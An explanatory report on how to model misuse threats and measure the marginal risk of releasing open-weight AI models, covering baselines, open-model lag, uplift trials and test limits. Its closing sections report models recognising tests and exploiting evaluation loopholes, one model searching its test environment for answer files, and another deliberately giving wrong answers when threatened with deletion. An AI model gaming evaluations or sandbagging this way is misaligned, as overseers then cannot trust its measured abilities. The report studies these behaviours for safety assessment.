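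The researcher already knows basic biology, so a quiz on it would reveal little about what the model adds. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help with planning, using participants with expertise, such as postdoctoral researchers. They should have the equipment and materials of a university laboratory, or a safe imitation of them. Because the work takes months, an afternoon is too short for the test. Participants need enough time to get used to the model and recover from mistakes.

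A model could help the criminals most by supplying knowledge they lack. The test for this threat should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets people with less expertise carry out an attack. Participants should be comfortable with AI tools but new to the target. They should work as a team over several linked sessions within a week, with a generous computing budget.

If a developer described both misusers as "moderately capable", it might use the same test for both. For example, it could give students a two-hour quiz and report a result that applies to neither the researcher nor the criminals.

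Testers rarely have exactly the same resources as the people they imitate. NIST recommends comparing these resources and compensating for any gap. For instance, a team with less time than a real attacker could get more access to the model or start with part of the task already done.

Zhang's examples also show that tiers are hard to assign. The researcher has little experience beyond consumer chat interfaces, which matches the Basic tier, but Zhang puts the researcher in the Intermediate tier, which is for people who run a model themselves. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but Zhang puts them in the Dedicated tier, which is for people who own and control it. The choice of tier matters for the researcher's test, because only someone who relies on a company's chat interface has to get past its filters.

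### How many tries does the misuser get?

Testers often let a model attempt a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call this pass@5 for five attempts and pass@100 for a hundred. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% with five attempts and 63% with a hundred.

A profile of the misuser gives a reason to use one of these figures rather than the other. If each attempt costs $20 in computing, a misuser with just under $1,000 can afford 49 attempts and has a 39% chance of success, while one with $50,000 can afford 2,500 and is almost certain to succeed. Time can also limit the number of attempts. If each takes a day, a misuser with a week gets seven attempts and a 7% chance, unless they can afford to run several copies of the model at once.

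These calculations fail if attempts are not independent. A model that lacks an essential piece of knowledge may fail the same way every time. An average success rate of 1% could mean that the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case more attempts would not help. Testers can check whether more attempts help by repeating the same tasks and reporting the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Readers who assume a different number of attempts can then use the figure that fits.

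The number of misusers has a similar effect. If a thousand people each make five independent attempts at a task with a 1% success rate, about 49 of them will succeed at least once. RAND likewise cautions that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations.

### Skilled people can equip unskilled ones

Publishing the weights makes it harder to treat misusers one at a time. Tse and colleagues divide people who might misuse an open-weight model into four types:

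- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made software and published tricks
- skilled developers, who can alter a model on one machine with public tools
- professional teams, who can retrain a model fully and build systems around it
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a developer's

Tse and colleagues think the interaction between these types matters more than any one of them, because professional teams can pass altered copies of the model on to ordinary users. The developer cannot give one type access while denying it to another.

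A lone researcher who can't modify a model may still be able to use one that somebody else has modified. For an open-weight release, the developer should therefore assume in the researcher's profile that they have access to the best modified version others are likely to share. The profile should not change the researcher's laboratory, money or time, or any practical skill the model can't supply. A realistic test would give a participant with the researcher's background a model modified by a skilled team.

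Developers shouldn't assume that every altered copy will reach every misuser. A skilled group needs a reason to publish its work, and a state agency might prefer to keep a dangerous model to itself. The cost of running the largest models also stops some misusers, although it stops fewer if someone offers the altered model as an online service.

The two classifications also disagree about how unusual the ability to alter a model is. Tse and colleagues put people who do it with public tools in the second of four types. Zhang puts anyone who changes the weights in the fourth of five tiers, labelled Expert. Under Zhang's labels, a developer that decided to ignore experts could ignore people who need only one machine and free software. Developers should state what a misuser can do instead of relying on the name of a tier.

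### What to keep out of the public version

The bottleneck is the most useful part of a threat model for testers, who use it to decide what to measure, but also for attackers.

Publishing a description of the actor carries much less risk. Reading that a developer is worried about a trained biologist with $1,000 and six months doesn't teach anyone how to make a weapon. Developers can usually publish the actor's profile, the general kind of harm, the number of attempts, the comparison they used and the overall result. They should withhold the detailed sequence of steps, the test questions for the hardest steps, and any successful answers. NIST suggests that developers share sensitive documentation only with the appropriate national security authorities, and Zhang would remove hazardous details from the proposed public registry.

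Reviewers with access to the full version could then check whether the developer had left out an important step, whether the test measured the real bottleneck, and whether the public summary was fair. They would also need to know that the developer wrote its threat model before seeing the results. A developer can prove this without revealing the text by publishing a cryptographic hash beforehand, a short code calculated from the document. If even one word of the document later changes, the code no longer matches.

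Suitable reviewers may be hard to find. NIST notes that information about some threats, such as chemical and biological weapons, may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack access to the experts they need. A government reviewer might know of a way to cause harm that a company has missed but be unable to explain it. The reviewer could still tell the company that its threat model is incomplete, or run an additional test and report only the result.

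A threat model for sexual images made without consent needs less secrecy, because the steps for making them are few and widely known. Developers can describe that threat almost completely in public, so researchers and victims' groups can check the description against what they see.

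## Compared with what should the added risk be measured?

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. A person who writes a fraudulent email with a newly published model might have written an equally good one with an older model. If so, the release has made little difference. The marginal risk a developer finds therefore depends on its baseline, which is the situation it compares the release with.

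### Six steps for estimating added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging how much open-weight models add to a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
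3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The added risk can depend as much on existing defences as on the model's ability. Email services filter out many fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes better ones may not lead to many more victims.

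Kapoor and colleagues then examined one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse: biological attacks, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient, disinformation, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. The study of fraudulent emails did not examine whether the messages would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. The study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of running the accounts that spread it, which is probably larger. The study of biological attacks did not compare the model's information with what was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that incomplete analyses are not necessarily flawed, but the gaps left it unknown whether the marginal risk was high or low.

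They also worked through two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run it on a laptop or phone. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model to do it. A closed model would not obviously have been safer, since its provider can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a programmer doing the same.

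Both findings describe early 2024. The finding about software flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show that open models have since become much better at this work. A developer today would therefore have to repeat the analysis.

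The framework alone is not enough for a developer to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits and does not cover unforeseen risks. Some of these researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

NTIA adopted the idea in its 2024 report on open-weight models, and most of the public comments it received supported doing so. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

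- It is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same kind.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from weights that developers have already published.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It concluded that such risks and benefits were hard to assess with the evidence available in 2024. It also warned against using the comparison to justify releasing an unsafe system just because others exist.

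### One model, four baselines

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that could help with an online fraud that 1,000 people attempt each year. With only a search engine, 50 of them would succeed. With the best existing open-weight model, 200 would. The best closed model is more capable, but only 120 would succeed with it because of its safeguards. With the new model, 300 would succeed. Another developer will probably publish an equally capable model in six months.

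| Baseline | Successes without the new model | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50 a year | 250 a year |
| Best open-weight model | 200 a year | 100 a year |
| Best closed model, with safeguards | 120 a year | 180 a year |
| The world as others catch up | 200 a year now, 300 a year after six months | 50 in total |

All four results describe the same release. A misuser who can choose freely among the available tools will use the most helpful one, which here is the existing open-weight model, so 100 a year is the best estimate of what the release adds today. The comparison with web search includes 150 successes that the older open model had already made possible, but it is still useful for showing how much the risk has risen since before people had such models.

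Hosting the new model instead of publishing it would prevent 100 successes a year, reducing the total from 300 to 200, because misusers could still turn to the older open model. The closed model may seem the natural comparison for a developer choosing between hosting and publishing, but using it would overstate the reduction as 180 by assuming that successes would fall to 120.

The comparison also depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If misusers could get around them and succeed 280 times a year, the closed model would become their best existing tool, and publishing the new one would add only 20 successes. An open release therefore looks safer the worse other companies protect their models. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues advise checking a closed model's safeguards rather than assuming that they work.

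The fourth baseline relies on a forecast. If the other developer takes two years instead of six months, the release adds 200 successes instead of 50. The forecast can also be circular. Two developers might each publish because they expect the other to do so soon, even though neither would have published if it had expected the other to wait.

### How long do open models take to catch up?

Forecasts of this kind usually start from how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. In April 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released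 three days later, scored 158.2.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the estimates. If the open model had needed a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months. The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best models.

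For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, finds that leading open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The longer one comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In one of these, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model that was nearly seven months older.

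AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it comes from tests on only a few simulated networks, which lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. The tests cover only cyber skills and predate GLM-5.3. They also can't show how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen.

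Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. On cyber tasks, it has shortened from the six to ten months AISI found for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's four months is slightly longer than the three-month average it found for January 2023 to October 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data to put the general lag at four to eight months.

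A lag of a few months can support opposite conclusions. A company considering publishing the weights of its best closed model can argue that this would only bring forward abilities that open models will soon have anyway. AISI sees the same months as time for defenders to prepare with the most capable closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders can fix most of the flaws in that time, publishing early does much more harm than the short lag suggests, but waiting achieves less if they would leave the flaws unfixed anyway.

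Equal ability also doesn't mean equal risk, because a misuser can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model. A misuser with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs with Claude, 21 with GLM or 840 with DeepSeek.

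### Small increases add up

Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the risk by 10% from its level after the previous release. Each developer can truthfully describe its model's marginal risk as small, but after the tenth release the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59).

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces this problem to the choice between two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every release. The paper's review found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which kind they use. Özcan and colleagues similarly criticized OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss as "based on a moving target".

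The calculation assumes that each model improves on the last. Ten models of equal ability would raise the risk by roughly one step, not ten, because a misuser who has one of them gains little from the other nine. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a misuser might combine two models with slightly different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, even if the new model is no worse than the old one.

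Williams and colleagues studied companies' safety policies as of October 2025 and found that at least six of thirteen developers referred to competitors' models when judging marginal risk. OpenAI's policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable protection, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remained more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar provision and said it would also press the US government to regulate. Williams and colleagues fear that one careless release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could take fewer precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

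A company that relies on such a provision must judge its rival's model correctly, which is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could not be certain whether its own model had crossed the company's threshold for stronger protections. Rivals' open-weight models are easier to judge because anyone can download and test them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety policies especially valuable for risks that a model raises above the level already possible with existing tools. According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum has also warned that companies' use of this added, or marginal, risk could lead to "risk creep".

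A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, makes a blunter objection. It counts only three to ten developers of the most advanced models, so on a naive estimate each developer's share of the total risk should be between a third and a tenth. If the total is unacceptable, a tenth of it is hardly negligible. The argument is strongest if the developers' risks are largely separate. If their models are close substitutes, removing one reduces the total by much less than a tenth.

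### Fixed baselines and what is already available

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, and a rule blocks any release that raises it by more than 20%. The rule blocks none of them if developers compare each model with its predecessor, but it blocks the second if they compare each model with the situation before the first release, because two increases of 10% make 21%.

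A fixed baseline is hard to preserve. Testers can ask a control group to work without AI, but search engines now put AI-written answers among their results, so recreating the web search of 2023 takes some effort. An old open-weight model is a better baseline, because its weights do not change and testers can rerun it years later. Neither baseline reflects later changes in society's defences, which may have become stronger or weaker.

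The more serious problem is that a fixed baseline can block a release that adds little risk. If a model that exceeds the limit is already on thousands of computers, refusing to publish an equally capable one will stop few misusers. It will also deprive other people of whatever the second model does better, such as working in a language that the first handles badly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to treating safeguards in models as a complete solution, and points to other ways society can stop harm. Social media platforms can moderate content, security companies can fix flaws, and suppliers of fertiliser and synthetic biology services can control access to what someone would need for a weapon.

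The argument from availability is convincing if a new model is no more useful to misusers than one they can already download. It is weaker if the new model is slightly better, much cheaper or easier to alter. It doesn't apply if the comparable model is available only with another company's safeguards, or if a rival is expected to publish it but hasn't yet.

A cumulative review would handle the remaining problem. At regular intervals, reviewers would estimate how much all releases together had raised the risk since a fixed date. They could not undo earlier releases, but they could lower the limit for the next one or call for stronger defences elsewhere. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* likewise recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers can help by reporting how each model compares with the best one people can already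 download, to show how much risk the release would add, and with the situation at a fixed earlier date, to show how much risk has built up. If the release would add little risk but much has already built up, blocking it will do little, and the case for better defences is strong.

### Deaths from misuse against safety research

Some people accept that a release would add a serious risk and still think it could be worthwhile. Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He wrote it soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

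Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that open-weight models at this level would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. That is an average over many possible outcomes, most of them without a catastrophe. He puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are as large. But he thinks open weights would also reduce the danger that much more powerful AI systems will later escape human control. Researchers outside the large companies could retrain the models and study their internals, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. He thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths. He doesn't campaign for such releases, because the expected deaths are so many and the gain is uncertain, but he advises people mainly worried about losing control of AI not to campaign against them.

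Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths starts from Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach his total of 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. He expects rare, much deadlier outbreaks to account for a large part of the risk, so his total is possible, but it doesn't follow from the figures he gives. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt such an attack.

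Greenblatt's 100,000 also measures the risk from all such open-weight models together, not the marginal risk of a single release. He compares a world with these models to one in which nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards. Once one developer has published a model at this level, a second developer's equally capable model adds far fewer deaths. His baseline may have been too favourable even in 2025, because he thought it plausible that some closed models on the market had this ability without such safeguards. The baseline is even less certain now, because Kimi K2.6 scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on Epoch's general index, although the index does not show whether it is equally capable in biology.

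The benefit depends on how dangerous one thinks later AI systems will be. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across all outcomes, or about 1.6 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. On that estimate, a year of open weights would save 100,000 lives if it reduced the danger by about one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 1% of humanity, the reduction would have to be about one part in 800. Someone who thinks a takeover is nearly impossible would not find any benefit large enough.

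With such large numbers at stake, it matters more whether open weights reduce the danger at all than by how much. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful. If that harm even slightly outweighed the gain in safety research, open weights would add to both kinds of death. He does not try to prove that the net effect is positive, and says it depends on quantities that are hard to estimate. He also expects it to turn negative once models can speed up AI research considerably, perhaps by a factor of 1.5.

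Some of the deaths could be avoided even if developers published the weights. Greenblatt thinks that removing dangerous virology texts from the training data might cut the risk by half or more, and that stricter checks by companies that sell made-to-order DNA could remove most of it at this level of ability. Giving safety researchers deeper access to closed models would also weaken the case for accepting the deaths, because open weights would then add much less to their research.

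## What can current misuse tests establish?

Every estimate of marginal risk depends on how much a model would help a misuser. Developers measure this in three main ways, which Zhang lists as automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. An automated assessment, usually a benchmark, scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a similar group without it.

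Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model, but they don't involve human users. Uplift trials come closest to real misuse, but they can take months, so few are done.

### What a benchmark score means

Developers widely use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Its questions describe practical problems in virology experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took.

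Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 VCT questions that don't require images. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, answered 52% correctly, and GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%. Human experts scored 21.1% on these questions.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes guessing nearly useless, but it also widens the gap between models and experts. Suppose each question has six statements, judged independently. An expert who judges 77% of statements correctly would get 21% of questions right (0.77⁶), and a model that judges 90% correctly would get 53%, so a 13-point lead on statements becomes a 32-point lead on the test.

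A high score on a multiple-choice virology test shows that a model can pick out good advice when an expert has described the problem and written the options. A novice would have to describe the problem without an expert's help, notice when the model was wrong, and do the physical work. To carry out an attack, the novice would also need materials, a way to avoid detection, and the intent to kill people.

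Some newer benchmarks close one of these gaps by making the model do the work itself. In one task from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model uses software to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could reassemble. Leading models match or beat experts on the benchmark as a whole. The researchers also checked one result in a laboratory, where a model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a robot. This is better evidence than a multiple-choice score, although it covers only one step of a long process.

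Tests of hacking ability can establish more because a cyberattack happens entirely on computers. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, the model carries out the attack itself, so testers don't have to guess whether a human could follow its advice. However, these networks lack active defenders.

### What red-teaming adds

Unlike a fixed benchmark, a specialist can ask a model follow-up questions to get missing details. The specialist can also rephrase a request that the model refuses and judge whether the result would work. Red-teaming by specialists is therefore good at proving that a model can give a particular kind of help. In December 2025, according to Hindustan Times, two scientists at RAND showed that commercially available models could assist with a particularly difficult stage of producing poliovirus.

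A specialist on a red team may know enough to recognise a wrong answer and ask again, while a novice may act on it. A red team without a comparison group also can't tell how much its members would have achieved with a search engine.

RAND addressed the second problem in an earlier study with models from the summer of 2023. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have stood out from the ordinary variation between them.

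### Two uplift trials with different results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which ran between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless substitutes and kept the tasks separate. They gave participants goals but no protocols, and let them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All participants had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

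The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three, as did four of the 77 with AI models.

Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied biology work done on a computer. The study, by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task, either with models or without.

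| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Measure of success | Completing all three core tasks | Answering or solving a task correctly |
| With internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
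| With models | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Estimated effect (95% interval) | 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times the odds of success (2.63 to 6.87) |

The two estimates of the effect use different measures. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the increase in their odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

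On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. The experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues, scored 22.2%. Models helped on every set of tasks except a long virology problem for which the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper. Much of the models' benefit may therefore come from finding the right source.

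The laboratory trial also gave some signs that models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The estimate of 1.42 comes from an analysis of all five tasks combined. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate's interval ranges from a slight disadvantage from using models to a large benefit.

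### Why the results do not contradict each other

Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could make an experiment work. A participant with a written question can copy a model's answer and get full marks. In the laboratory, a participant first has to work out what to ask, and a single wrong reagent can ruin a week's work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

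A common explanation for the laboratory result is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because text can't show how to handle cells. But more than half the novices without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to require a lot of tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as protection, since the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

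The models' mistakes are another possible explanation. Participants had the most trouble with the models when assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle.

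The distinction between bad advice and a lack of manual skill matters for forecasts, because developers can correct bad advice in the next model, while a lack of skill may last longer.

### A trial of attack plans

A trial can also test planning alone. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with little expertise to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The researchers came from Amazon, which wanted to test a model before release, and from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. One group planned with a search engine and another with the model. A third group planned without the model, then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

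The researchers set their rule in advance. The model had to improve at least one measure by 10% or more of its scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this rule. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and reports that the revised model no longer crossed the thresholds.

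The rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it may miss real dangers. In at least one of the four fields, the model had significant but opposite effects on new and revised plans. A model that helped beginners write plans from scratch would pass if it also made existing plans worse.

Nobody can check the experts' grades by carrying out the plans, and the experts differed widely. For biological plans written or revised with the model, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues compared the lower figure with a 4% threshold they derived from 89 past biological plots. Using the lower figure is defensible because an attack has to work both technically and operationally, but the higher figure would have put the model over the threshold.

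### How much does a negative result rule out?

A model with a 5% success rate on a dangerous task still has about a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Sixty straight failures are therefore good evidence against success rates above 5%, but provide little evidence against lower rates. To rule out a 1% rate with the same confidence, testers need about 300 failures without a success, and to rule out 0.1% they need about 3,000. They can run that many attempts on a computer, but repeating the same ten tasks tells them little about how the model would perform on a different one.

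This problem is harder in trials with people, which have to detect a difference between two groups. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But far fewer people finished. With only 6.6% of the internet-only group finishing, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the rate to about 12%. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%. For the usual target of an 80% chance, models would have had to raise the rate to roughly 20–22%.

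If models had multiplied the odds in the laboratory by 4.16, as they did on the computer tasks, about 23% of participants would have finished, and the trial would probably have detected the effect. The laboratory result is therefore reasonable evidence against an effect that large with those models and users, but poor evidence against a doubling.

Small increases in the success rate can matter a great deal if many people try or if one success could kill thousands. A trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. Nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial of that size for every new model. Developers can at least report the largest effect consistent with their results, since "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too small to detect one.

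Reflection AI's own uplift trial shows how easily a small study can lead to an overly strong conclusion. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous historical virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the groups is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model offers novices material help.

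The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group working without a model. It also doesn't establish how often a novice would do well with Kimi K3, since one high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. In assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe, the one participant who made progress deserves more attention than the median score of zero.

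### Why a test can get a model's ability wrong

Testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do. The best model working alone beat novices using models on most of the computer tasks for which Zhang and colleagues had figures. Models alone scored 49.2% on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices with models scored 25.3%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A misuser with more practice might get more help than these participants did. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra effort alone may not be enough.

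The number of attempts also affects the result. On a task testing whether a model can evade DNA suppliers' checks on orders, Beam averaged 27.9%, but the best of three attempts averaged 51.6%. A misuser who could recognise the best attempt would get much more from the model than the 27.9% average suggests.

Refusals can also lower a score. The VCT results in Reflection's report count a refusal as a wrong answer, so they don't show whether a model couldn't answer or declined to. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures refusal directly, using both dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless scientific ones, which it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests, more than most of the other models Reflection tested. This refusal rate measures Beam's safeguards rather than its knowledge.

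Flaws in a test can raise or lower scores. The software that runs the VCT asks for answers in a format that uses a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their answers as missing until Reflection corrected for it. A wrong answer key also lowers scores by penalising models that answer correctly. Leaked questions raise scores. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found full questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. A model may have been trained on the same pages.

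Longer tasks are also hard to judge. Beam's proposals for evading the DNA checks were often not in the scoring guide, and these received little or no credit. Three AI models scored the answers, and nobody tested the proposals in a laboratory. Beam may have deserved its low score, but a scoring guide based on known methods is poorly suited to identifying new ones.

### Models that recognise tests

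A test is a poor guide to real use if a model behaves differently when tested. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial, and suggests this as a possible explanation for a dip in one trial's results with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If so, the dip is weak evidence of the model's ability.

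Reflection looked for signs that Beam recognized when it was being tested by counting how often its written reasoning or answers mentioned being in a test. Except in tests with jailbreaking prompts, the rate was similar in safety evaluations and on ordinary user requests. That is mildly reassuring, but Reflection notes that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. During the biology tasks, Beam also searched its test environment for files whose names suggested answers or scoring rules, but found nothing useful.

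In another experiment, Reflection told models that they would be deleted if they showed advanced knowledge. Beam then gave wrong answers often enough for the researchers to study this, and a second AI model monitoring Beam could detect the behaviour with high accuracy. Developers can therefore catch some deliberate underperformance, but they know less about how well such monitoring works when a model picks up cues subtler than an explicit threat.

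### Results that go out of date

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so by then people could probably download models of similar general ability to those in the trial.

Rodriguez and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the trial's result still holds. They report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one of their examples, an older model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model gets both right. Assembling DNA was one of the tasks that kept most participants in the trial from finishing. Better advice may still not be enough for a novice to succeed, but a trial of older models can't show that.

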